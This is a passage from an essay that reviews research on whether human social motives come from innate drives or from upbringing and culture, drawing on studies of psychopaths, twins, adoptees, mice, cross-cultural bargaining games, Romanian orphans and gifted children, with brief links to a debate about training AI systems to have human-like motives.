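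Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested whether psychopaths really lack moral understanding. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders from the same centre and 35 healthy men. Each man considered 21 moral dilemmas. In seven, he could cause harm from a distance, for example by flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley killed one person instead of five. In the other 14, the harm was more personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

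Most people find the second kind of act harder to accept. In a separate online sample of 672 Dutch adults, acceptance averaged 75% for the impersonal harms and 37% for the personal ones. All three groups of men drew the same distinction, and the groups differed so little that chance would produce differences at least as large about 81% of the time. On a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises, not to steal and so on, the psychopathic offenders averaged 276 points, the healthy men 286 and the other offenders 290. These differences were not significant either.

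The men's bodies did react differently to a standard stress test, which usually involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel of judges. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. The result is relevant because being judged by strangers should bother a person with a normal Approval Reward. However, cortisol is a measure of stress in general, so the test can't show which drive was responsible.

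Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it. These men seem to be adults who resemble Millidge's child, who knows what "honest" means but does not care, and they support Byrnes's claim that observation alone does not supply a motive. But the experiment measured only the men's moral knowledge, and Cima and colleagues inferred that they did not care from their crimes and weak emotional reactions. The three groups may also have had very different childhoods, so the missing motive could result from bad upbringing as easily as from abnormal drives.

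Other researchers have questioned the finding about knowledge too. The men answered "Would you do it?", which asks what they would choose, not whether the choice would be right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people answer the two questions differently. If that is correct, the Dutch experiment asked the question that should have revealed a difference and still found none, perhaps because 14 men were too few. In four of the 11 dilemmas where a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic offenders said yes more often than the other men, by 20 to 40 percentage points.

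It is also unclear how psychopathic the 14 men were. The researchers used a cut-off of 26 out of 40 on a checklist, while North American studies usually require 30. They reported an average score of 27.08, with a standard deviation of 8.61. If every man had scored at least 26, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 4, so either the figures contain a mistake or some of the men scored below the cut-off.

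Larger bodies of evidence suggest that psychopaths' moral judgment is nearly normal. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that studies of explicit moral judgment had found no consistent deficits. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. A difference that small seems unlikely to explain why psychopaths behave so differently from other people.

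The small average may hide a larger problem with particular judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that trolley problems test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When the researchers asked volunteers separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, they did find an effect of psychopathy. The pyjamas result can be disputed in a similar way. *Psychopaths and blame* describes an experiment by Eyal Aharoni and others, who told offenders that half the acts on a list were moral violations and half broke conventions. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse sorting, but its emotional component did. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, so some offenders may have worked out the expected answers without sharing the judgments behind them.

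Another experiment asked American online workers either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in their personal standards, they would predict society's answers as well as anyone else. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, concludes that their personal standards and their understanding of society's standards both seem to contribute to the difference. So psychopaths probably do know right from wrong without caring much about it, but they may know a little less than the Dutch study's title suggests.

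Psychopaths still have ordinary human motives, such as wanting money, sex, excitement and power over others. If they are missing an innate social reward, its absence has removed a few motives from the normal human range and left the others in place. This fits a theory with several separate drives better than one in which a single mechanism maintains all human motives.

### What twin studies measure

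Researchers usually test whether callousness has an innate source by studying twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, and parents do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect the trait, the extra resemblance is evidence that genes contribute to differences in it.

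Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used this method on 8,958 pairs of British twins. Mothers rated their twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 for callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, which in some children precede psychopathy. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's starting levels and 43.6% of the variation in how those levels changed. These estimates call for caution because mothers who know their twins are identical may rate them as more alike than they are.

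Twin studies have also found that personal values and personality share some genetic influences. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) studied this link using DNA in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*. They gave each person a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. They compared the scores with what people considered important in life, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and security, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

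People with a higher genetic score for neuroticism tended to give more weight to the values on one side of the circle and less to those on the other, and the association rose and fell in a wave around the whole circle. Genes thus seem to influence how people rank a set of values that nearly everyone recognises. The result does not suggest a gene for any one value.

Families influence some attitudes much more than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared twins and their relatives on authoritarianism, which is roughly a readiness to defer to authority and punish people who break with convention, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Genetic differences mattered about equally for both. Parents also passed on authoritarianism through the environment they provided, but they had a negligible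 influence of this kind on social dominance orientation, where differences came mainly from each person's individual circumstances. Differences in authoritarianism were larger among adults than among adolescents, and the increase came from surroundings that twins shared. Learning therefore continues to matter after childhood, even for attitudes that are partly heritable.

None of these percentages can show what keeps human motives human. Heritability is the share of the *differences* between people that goes with genetic differences, and a motive that everyone has produces no differences. Suppose the strength of a person's wish for company is

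M = c + G + E

where c is the part that all people have in common, G is the effect of the genes that vary between people, and E is the effect of experiences that vary between people. If G and E are independent, heritability is

h² = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

The constant c doesn't affect heritability. If G and E each have a variance of 4, heritability is 50% whether c is 0 or 100. It is also 50% whether c comes from circuitry that every human inherits or from the care that every human who survives infancy receives. The dispute between the innate-drive view and the learned-value view is about the source of c, which a twin study can't identify however many twins it includes.

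Heritability also depends on how much people's environments differ. If better schools and parenting made experiences more alike, so that the variance of E fell from 4 to 1, heritability would rise from 50% to 80% with no change in anyone's genes. Genes can also act through learning. A fearless toddler may exhaust her parents' patience, so that she gets less affection and becomes more callous. A twin study would usually count much of this as a genetic effect, although a more patient family could have prevented it.

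The 76.5% figure makes it more plausible that children differ from birth in something relevant to caring about other people. It doesn't mean that genes produce three quarters of a child's callousness, or that parents can do little about it.

### Children adopted at birth

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because the children are raised by people other than their biological parents. The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 children in the United States who were placed with adoptive parents at a median age of two days. A 2016 paper from the study tested whether the biological mothers' antisocial behaviour predicted callous-unemotional behaviour in the children. The biological mothers answered ten questions about serious antisocial or illegal acts, and the adoptive mothers rated the children at 27 months.

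The biological mothers' behaviour weakly predicted callousness in their children. A child whose biological mother scored one standard deviation higher was on average 0.16 standard deviations more callous. The mothers' behaviour did not predict defiance or poor attention. The link may not be purely genetic, because the biological mothers also carried the children through pregnancy, although the researchers adjusted for complications before and around birth.

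The researchers had also filmed 334 of the adoptive mothers for three minutes while they got their 18-month-olds to tidy up. Observers counted remarks such as "good job" and "thanks for picking that up". Children who heard more praise were less callous nine months later, even after the researchers adjusted for how callous they were at 18 months. The adjustment was needed because callous toddlers might get less praise.

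Praise also weakened the effect of the inherited risk. Among children whose adoptive mothers praised them little, one standard deviation more antisocial behaviour in the biological mother went with 0.24 standard deviations more callousness. Among those praised a lot, the figure was 0.01. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), which also drew on a cohort of 561 adopted children, found two inherited routes to callousness. One ran from fearlessness in the biological mother to fearlessness in the child, and positive parenting weakened it. The other began with a biological mother who showed little interest in being close to others.

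This is the best human evidence against a purely biological explanation of callousness. It also counts against explaining callousness purely by upbringing, since the biological mothers' behaviour mattered even though they didn't raise the children. But few of the children had serious behavioural problems, and their adoptive families were unusually well off, with incomes typically above $100,000. A toddler who seldom seems guilty may also be perfectly affectionate at ten. The study therefore can't show that a child who lacked some social drive altogether would develop ordinary motives through praise.

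There is also reason to doubt that it could, because praise rewards only a child who likes being praised. On Byrnes's view, the warm mothers succeeded because their children innately liked approval and the mothers gave them plenty of it. The adoption results fit a learned liking for praise equally well, because the researchers did not measure how rewarding each child found it.

### A need for company in mice

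Researchers can switch an animal's circuits on and off, which they cannot ethically do to a child. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman, Dulac and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct evidence so far that a mammal has innate circuitry for wanting company. The researchers separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. An hour of company satisfied the need that had built up over five days, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

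Recordings from the hypothalamus revealed two groups of neurons. One was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived, and the other did the reverse. Liu and colleagues then used light to activate the first group in mice that had not been isolated. These mice sought company as if they had been alone, and they avoided a chamber where the light came on, so the activity was apparently unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons in isolated mice made them less eager for company. Activating the second group had a similar effect, and the mice preferred the chamber where it happened. Each experiment used only about six to ten mice, but together they show that these neurons help cause the motive to seek company, which recordings alone could not have shown.

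The circuit uses touch as a crude sign of company. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, became as lonely as mice kept entirely alone. After running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth 30 times, isolated mice were less eager for company, whereas an unlined tunnel made no difference. The touch of the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the neurons that had been active during isolation. This is close to what Byrnes and Turner would expect of an innate drive, since soft contact in a mouse's normal life nearly always means another mouse.

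Liu and colleagues also compared six inbred strains of mice, all housed in groups before the experiment. Every strain sought more company after isolation, but some did so much more strongly than others. The differences between strains would count towards heritability but the shared need would not, even though it is the better evidence of an innate drive.

In one experiment, the researchers came close to the test at the start of this section. They bred mice that lacked certain touch-sensing neurons throughout life, and after isolation these mice wanted company less than normal mice did. The change in innate equipment had weakened a social motive but not removed it. The researchers suggest that other touch neurons accounted for the remaining motive, but learning might have contributed too. In a stricter test, researchers would silence the isolation neurons from birth, raise the mice with their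 sisters and see whether the mice learned to want company anyway.

People probably have some equivalent of this circuit, since the hypothalamus regulates bodily needs in both mice and humans, and prolonged isolation distresses both. But these experiments do not establish that humans have the same two groups of neurons. Even the mice varied, and one of the two strains the researchers studied most closely showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Humans also depend much less on touch. A telephone call can relieve loneliness without it, so the human need for company must respond either to other innate cues, such as voices, or to what people have learned about one another.

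A need for company is also much simpler than most of the social motives that matter to experts. An hour of company was enough for the mice, but few scientists are satisfied so quickly by recognition. Scientists also care about who respects them and for what, and the mouse experiments don't explain how an animal could come to care about that.

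## How far upbringing and culture change what people want

Societies differ in what earns respect and in whose respect people want. Comparing them is the reverse of studying unusual brains, because upbringing changes while the brain's circuitry stays much the same. If innate drives fix what people want for its own sake, people raised under very different norms should differ only slightly, or only in how they get the same things.

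Two very different customs, such as those of the Jains and the Mongols, may serve the same wish for approval, so an observer needs further evidence to tell whether the motives differ too.

### Offers to strangers in 15 societies

University students from Pittsburgh to Tokyo play a well-known bargaining game in much the same way. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and they shared far less than the students did. Twelve field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller analysis.

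In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. The players don't know who their partners are and play only once, and here the sum was usually worth at least a day's wages. A second player who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

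No society played this way. In about half of them people accepted nearly every offer, as the selfish model predicts, but the proposers still offered much more than the minimum. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money, whereas student averages fall between 40% and 45%. The patterns often resembled daily life, as these results from Henrich and colleagues show:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Everyday practice |
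|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families live and work largely on their own |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | A large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch for others to find and divide |
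| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | Tested only with invented offers | Whaling crews divide each catch by strict rules |

Two features of economic life predicted the averages. One was how much people gain by working with others outside their close family, and the other was how far they live by markets. To rank the societies, the field researchers stood in a line, compared the people they had studied with those of their neighbours in the line, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. The 2005 analysis fitted the formula

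average offer = 0.261 + 0.021P + 0.012M

where P is the rank for gains from cooperation and M combines market exchange with the size of settlements and political complexity. The Machiguenga have P = 1 and M = 4.5, which gives a predicted offer of 34%. The Lamalera have P = 7 and M = 9, which gives 52%. The formula puts the two societies in the right order but understates the gap between them.

These two rankings explained 47% of the variation between the societies' averages, down from 68% with slightly different measures in 2001. They explain much less of the variation in individual offers, very roughly 6% (0.47 × 0.12), because the society a player came from accounted for only about 12% of it. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently explain the rest. The analysis also cannot show whether trade makes people share with strangers or whether people who share with strangers find it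 easier to trade.

Some of the sharpest contrasts were between neighbours, which weakens the case for a genetic explanation but doesn't rule it out. In one Ecuadorian community where Achuar and Quichua people often marry one another, Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. The researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The figures are rough, with only 14 or 15 proposers on each side, but the gap is large, and neither genes nor strategy explains it easily.

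### Different motives or different expectations

A generous offer may come from caution. Suppose a proposer thinks an offer of 40% is certain to be accepted and an offer of 10% has a two-thirds chance. The larger offer leaves her with 60% of the money. The smaller one leaves her with 90% two times out of three, which is also 60% on average. If she dislikes gambling, she will make the larger offer even if she doesn't care about fairness.

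Henrich and colleagues tested this explanation. In most groups where they could estimate the most profitable offer, people offered more than that. Players in two of the societies also did separate gambling tasks, in which they favored risk. However, the researchers conceded that proposers who were very pessimistic about being refused might have made similar offers out of caution.

The dictator game removes this complication, because the second player must take whatever the first one gives. The Orma, herders in Kenya, still gave 31% on average, the Tsimane of Bolivia 32% and the Hadza 20%. Few or none of them gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students. Some people evidently wanted to share, or at least to be people who share, even when no partner could punish them.

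The Au results suggest that people with different customs can still share the same motive. Some Au proposers offered more than half, and their partners often refused. Among the Au, a gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, and a debtor has lower status. A player who turns down 60% may be protecting his status, as people everywhere do, because his culture has taught him that accepting a large gift threatens it.

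In another game, Orma players could contribute to a common pot that the experimenter enlarged and divided equally. They immediately called it the harambee game, after the local custom of collecting money for a school or a road, in which richer households are expected to pay more. Richer players did contribute more to the pot, but they did not offer more in the ultimatum game. They seem to have learned a rule for a familiar situation, since a general taste for generosity should have affected both games.

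An article in Evonomics adds that the games measure how people treat strangers when cash is involved, and don't measure generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger 15% may be keeping the rest for his children. The low offers therefore show that some societies teach people to care less about anonymous partners, but they aren't evidence that people there care less about others in general.

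Henrich and colleagues give learning a large role, arguing that people evolved to acquire the preferences that suit whatever society they are born into, and that norms such as treating strangers fairly become goals in their own right. They also conclude that human social behaviour can vary only within limits.

### When children begin to follow local norms

If people acquire these preferences by learning, young children in different societies should behave more alike than their parents do. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from Hadza camps to Berlin. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give one to an absent child or adult who would never learn the chooser's identity.

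After watching a video in which a local person said that both choices were fine, 54% of American adults shared, compared with 20% of Hadza and 20% of Shuar adults (the Shuar are an Amazonian people). In seven of the societies, the adults then judged which of two messages was more correct, one praising sharing and the other praising keeping both rewards. Those who preferred the generous message had about five times the odds of having shared (a log-odds coefficient of 1.61). Some may have been justifying their earlier choice. But people were also more likely to share if they lived where others favoured the generous message, which self-justification does not easily explain.

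Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about eight, and did so reliably by about ten. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), an earlier study, found that children in all six of its societies shared less as they approached middle childhood when sharing meant giving something up. The Psychologist, apparently describing the same research, reports that after the age of eight American children became more generous, Aka children in central Africa followed a little later, and Fijian children grew still more selfish into early adolescence. The groups diverged only when sharing meant giving something up. House and colleagues did not see the early decline in their later experiment, perhaps because the children no longer faced their partners.

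The later experiment also varied what children heard in six of the societies. Some watched an adult say that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, and others heard the opposite. Compared with a neutral message, the generous one multiplied the odds of sharing by more than four, and the selfish one cut them by nearly two thirds. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded by age four. In the other four societies the response became reliable at around six or seven, but overall it developed in much the same way everywhere.

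House and colleagues infer that all humans develop a readiness to follow norms, and that this readiness produces different behaviour in different places. The experiment supports the second part well, since the children gave up or kept rewards according to what a local adult had said. It is harder to tell whether the readiness is innate. Byrnes could attribute it to Approval Reward, but children everywhere also depend on adults, and might all learn it for that reason. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) leaves the same doubt. The 603 children in that study, from six societies, all began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood, after years among adults who did the same.

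The effect of one video might also fade within the hour, though Henrich and colleagues cite older experiments in which children who had watched a generous or selfish adult still behaved differently months later. The effects of harsher experience may last even longer. House and colleagues mention research in which children who had lived through civil war between the ages of seven and twelve shared much more equally, apparently for life, while those who had lived through it between three and six did not.

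### The New Soviet Man

The Soviet Union tried to change its citizens' motives for seventy years, a much longer test than experiments with children, which last minutes. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take the failure of this attempt as evidence that culture matters, "but it doesn't matter enough."

A telephone survey from May 1990 offers some support. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991), in *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, asked random samples of people in Soviet Moscow and New York the same questions. Muscovites were somewhat cooler towards business and less willing to use money to settle personal problems. But the two groups held similar views on fairness and income inequality, and were equally likely to think that a price rise could be unfair. *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995) reports that Iranians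 also gave similar answers to several of the questions when researchers repeated the survey in Tehran in 1994.

Seventy years of official hostility to capitalism had evidently not given Muscovites a different sense of what is fair in a market. But the interviews did not measure selflessness, the trait the New Soviet Man was supposed to have. Both selfish and generous people can think high prices are unfair. The similar answers could also come from shared experience rather than innate drives, since people in all three cities shopped, worked for pay and resented being overcharged.

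In a later study, *Hunting for Homo Sovieticus*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1992) distinguished people's attitudes from the situations they face, a distinction that applies to all such comparisons. People in communist countries hoarded goods and queued for hours because the shops were empty, so this behavior doesn't show that they were unusually greedy or sociable. Attitudes are what people carry from one situation to another. To isolate them, the researchers described the same hypothetical situation to people in six countries and compared what they said they would do.

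The psychologist David McClelland measured ambition by counting references to personal achievement in each country's popular stories. The communist Soviet Union scored 2.10, close to the United States at 2.24, while Japan, a capitalist success, scored only 1.29. But these scores may partly reflect what people expect. In one study, ambitious men who worked for firms that offered no promotion had lower scores three years later.

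Germany is a better test, because one population lived under two systems for about forty years. In 2007 the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared former East and West Germans in a large national survey. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for the unemployed, the sick and the old, even after the researchers allowed for people's economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older East Germans, who had lived longest under communism. It was shrinking, and the researchers estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

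Roughly three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism had the most reason to go, so East and West Germans were not perfectly matched. But this selective migration doesn't readily explain why the gap in their views later narrowed, so communist rule probably did change what many people thought the state should do.

The results from Moscow and Germany are compatible because Shiller and colleagues asked mainly what is fair between buyers and sellers, while Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln asked who should look after people in need. An East German and a West German may both want a sick neighbour to be cared for but disagree about whose job that is. Such a disagreement is a lasting difference in learned values, but it falls short of a difference in what people want for its own sake. Shiller and colleagues also report scores from the psychologist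 Geert Hofstede in which East and West Germans were identical on unease about uncertainty and on deference to bosses.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Soviet propaganda did not remove ordinary self-interest. A selfless upbringing might still have done more, but Soviet children did not have one. They heard speeches about sacrifice at school and then watched adults trade favours for scarce goods. House and colleagues could not tell whether children follow what adults do or what adults call correct, because the two were too closely correlated in their data. In Soviet life the two often differed, and children who followed what adults did would have learned to look after themselves.

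### Children without a regular caregiver

Everyone in these comparisons had somebody to raise them. In Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, tens of thousands of children grew up in state institutions. They had food and shelter, but staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children. In 2000 Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and Charles Nelson started the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 of these children, most of them under two and a half. They assigned half at random to foster families and left the rest in ordinary state care, though some of those children later moved to families. Without random assignment, families might have chosen the healthiest or most affectionate children.

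When the project began, very few of the children had formed a full attachment to any adult. An attached child seeks out one particular person when frightened and takes comfort from them. By the age of three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment, compared with under a fifth of those assigned to remain in institutional care and about two thirds of Bucharest children who had always lived with their families.

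Many institutionalised children were indiscriminately friendly. They readily approached strangers, and some would walk off with one. This is roughly what you might expect if an innate drive for company had survived but had never become attached to particular people.

The project later measured the same callous-unemotional traits that the twin and adoption studies had measured. At about age twelve, children who had spent time in institutions had more of these traits than children who had not. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer than boys assigned to remain in institutions, partly because caregivers responded more to their distress. Foster care made no clear difference for girls.

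These results are strong evidence against the idea that innate drives produce normal affections in any surroundings. The children had no known defect in their reward circuitry at birth, yet many failed to develop attachments that nearly all other children form. But the results do not show that affection is simply taught. Early neglect also lowered the children's intelligence scores and altered their brain activity, so it may have damaged the circuits that make company rewarding. Perhaps foster parents taught affection, or perhaps they supplied the touch and attention that an innate system needs to develop. Both explanations predict that foster care will help, and help more if it starts early.

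### Limits on a range

Culture strongly influences whom people care about. In money-sharing experiments, people give strangers half the money in some places and a quarter in others, and the history of slavery shows that indifference can go much further. Culture also determines what earns esteem, which may be leaving a hidden catch for the neighbours, giving a gift too large to repay or publishing a proof. These are differences in what people want, not only in their manners, since people give up real money because of them, sometimes when no partner can reward or punish them.

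Researchers have found other motives wherever they have looked. In all 15 societies, people gave more than selfishness required, and many of their choices make sense only if they cared about their standing. In an experiment with 866 pairs of children from seven societies, children in all seven objected to getting less than a partner by middle childhood. Whether they also objected to getting more than the partner varied much more between societies. Resentment at getting less may therefore develop with little cultural support, while discomfort at getting more seems to need a good deal.

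This pattern rules out the strongest version of the innate view, in which upbringing supplies only skills and opinions. It fits the weaker claim that drives limit the range of human motives. Data from fifteen societies cannot show exactly where the limits lie, and the limits may not all come from drives. Some motives could be universal because every lasting society has to teach them. If a society taught its members to care about nobody, few of its children would survive, and it would die out before anyone could study it.

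According to Evonomics, chimpanzees accept any offer in the ultimatum game and show no measurable concern for fair shares, even when they would give up almost nothing by being fair. Chimpanzees also live in groups, so something more than group living must explain human fairness. But they lack human parents and human language as well as human genes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from genes or upbringing.

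The Romanian children show that even the usual range depends on ordinary care. Every society in the experiments, including those that share little with strangers, gives its infants a few people who hold them, feed them and respond when they cry. Where an institution failed to provide this, children with apparently ordinary innate drives formed weak or indiscriminate attachments, or none.

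## Whether gifted people's motives change as they become experts

Both sides of the debate assume that experts keep human motives as they surpass their teachers, but neither has offered much evidence. To test this, researchers have to question gifted people before they become experts and again once they have careers. They also have to find out how professional training affects people, because an education that steadily made students colder would weaken the optimist's case even if the graduates stayed recognisably human.

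### Gifted children twenty years later

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Its researchers found gifted 13-year-olds with the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and have followed more than 5,000 of them. In one large group, the children averaged 569 on the mathematics section, compared with 500 for college-bound school-leavers.

Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996), in *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, gave 203 gifted people the same questionnaire at 13 and at 33. Gordon Allport, who proposed functional autonomy, devised the questionnaire with two colleagues. It covers six kinds of concern: theoretical (finding out what is true), economic (usefulness and wealth), political (power and influence), aesthetic, social (love and care for others) and religious. Each person's six scores add up to 240, so scoring higher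 on one concern means scoring lower on at least one other.

Lubinski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.37 between scores at 13 and 33, on a scale where 0 means the earlier score doesn't help predict the later one and 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to the others. At 0.37, someone who scored one standard deviation above the group's average for theoretical concerns at 13 would, on average, score about a third of a standard deviation above it at 33. The earlier score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the later one (0.37²). Some of the apparent change is measurement error. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.8, the correlation between people's true values would be about 0.46 (0.37 / 0.8), which is still low enough to allow a great deal of real change.

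The researchers also correlated each person's rankings of the six concerns at the two ages and found a mean correlation of 0.30 and a median of 0.39. The concern ranked first at 13 was more likely than chance to rank first at 33, or to have been replaced by a closely related one. But if gifted people tend to rank theory high and religion low, the rankings of two different gifted people would also partly agree, so these figures may overstate how far individuals kept their own priorities.

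The gifted children's priorities shifted considerably as they grew up, but they shifted among six concerns that people everywhere recognise: truth, wealth, power, beauty, love and God. The questionnaire could not have detected any other motive, even one no human had ever had, because every participant had to divide 240 points among those six.

The participants' lives are better evidence that their motives stayed human. In 2014 the study's directors reported on 1,650 of them, about four decades after the first test. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, a far higher share than in the general population, and others were senior executives or lawyers at leading firms. The men and women differed in how they divided their time and in what they wanted from work and home, much as men and women do elsewhere. Lubinski (2023) followed up 525 former students from top science and engineering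 doctoral programmes and 334 people who had been profoundly gifted children. At about 50, they answered questions about their careers, families and sense of meaning in life.

According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, a little more than 12% of one group of gifted people achieved eminence within 35 years, and their abilities and values at 13 together predicted what kind. Lubinski draws on a theory that people are satisfied with work that meets their interests, and keep it when they perform well enough for their employers. Someone who finds such a job has little reason to change what she cares about.

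### How the gifted compare with everyone else

Experts' motives might have been unusual from the start, and studies that follow only gifted people would miss this. In *Ordinary extraordinary*, Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues (2020) compared 973 adolescents selected for high performance in science and mathematics with 1,261 others of about the same age. Their measures included the dark triad of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathic traits. In their subtitle, they describe the group differences as "elusive". A later review, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, also found it hard to tell from the literature whether gifted young people have distinctive non-intellectual traits.

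Ordinary adults' values are also fairly stable. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, people kept their rank relative to others on values nearly as well as on personality traits over three years. As they grew older, they became less materialistic and less purely self-interested. Three years is too short to compare directly with the gifted group's twenty, but nothing here suggests that high ability makes people's values develop differently.

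Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into four groups by their SAT scores at 13. Over the following decades, the higher groups accomplished more, with no sign of a threshold above which extra ability stopped mattering. If ability itself eroded human motives, researchers would have had some chance of noticing it in the highest groups. However, they did not design these studies to look for such an effect, and they measured accomplishments much more thoroughly than motives.

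Values that persist from age 13 onward fit both explanations of why motives stay human, because a 13-year-old has already had years of both teaching and innate rewards. Later changes in values are not necessarily learned either. Koenig, McGue and Krueger note that religiousness appears less heritable in studies of younger people than in studies of adults. A devout 13-year-old may go to church because her parents take her, then stop at 25 partly because her inherited temperament never inclined her to it. Her questionnaire answers would show a change in values that was partly genetic.

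### Whether economics makes people selfish

Economics students are the most studied case of professional training that might change motives, because much of their training assumes that people act in their own interest. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economics majors defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%. In a survey of American academics, about 9% of economists said they gave nothing to charity, at least twice the share in any other field.

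Frank and colleagues acknowledged that the gap could come from the courses or from the kind of person who chooses them. They had some evidence that the courses contributed. In other majors, students closer to graduation defected less, but economics majors showed little such decline. Students taught for a term by a game theorist also gave more cynical answers when asked whether they would return a lost envelope of money.

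Other results suggest that people's motives influence which subject they choose to study. Etzioni (2015) describes an experiment by John Carter and Michael Irons in which economics students made smaller offers than others in the ultimatum game. Carter and Irons found the same difference among beginners and concluded that training had not produced it. In Israel, economics students cared more than others about success and power, but those finishing their degrees cared no more about them than those just starting.

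Another doubt is that surveys show what people say, which may differ from what they feel or do (Conversable Economist, *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?*, 2014). Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen tested conduct directly in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996). They dropped 64 addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms, half of them where economics classes met. People returned 18 of the 32 envelopes (56%) from the economics classrooms and 10 of the 32 (31%) from the others. These numbers are too small to show that economists are more honest, but the result is not what we would expect if their training had made them greedy.

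Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, replied that the field evidence was ambiguous but that economics does teach students to expect selfishness. They added that people who expect a partner to defect nearly always defect themselves. If so, training might change conduct without changing motives. Suppose a student will cooperate whenever she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do the same. A course that lowers her estimate from 60% to 40% will make her defect, even though her motives are the same.

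More recent work casts doubt even on the change in expectations. Daniele Girardi, Samuel Bowles and two colleagues tested students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared the changes with those of students who had not taken them. They found no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish they thought other people were. A single course is a small part of an economist's education, but earlier researchers had attributed changes in students to about the same amount of teaching.

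### Empathy in medical school

Medical training lasts longer and exposes students to far more suffering. Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009), in *The devil is in the third year*, gave students in Philadelphia a questionnaire about empathy at intervals throughout medical school. Scores held steady for two years, then fell significantly in the third, when students start spending their days with patients. The 121 students whose answers the researchers could match from year to year showed a similar fall to the other 335, and it affected men and women in every kind of specialty.

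Thomas Jefferson University's later *National Study* found lower empathy among students further along in their training at medical schools across the United States. But it compared different students at one time, so it could not show that any individual had changed. *Humanism at heart* reports no significant decline among 209 students at another school over their third year. They had all taken a compulsory course in which they wrote about their patients, talked over distressing events and discussed fiction and film, so the study could not show whether the course prevented a decline. The University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* describes further work that disputes the decline.

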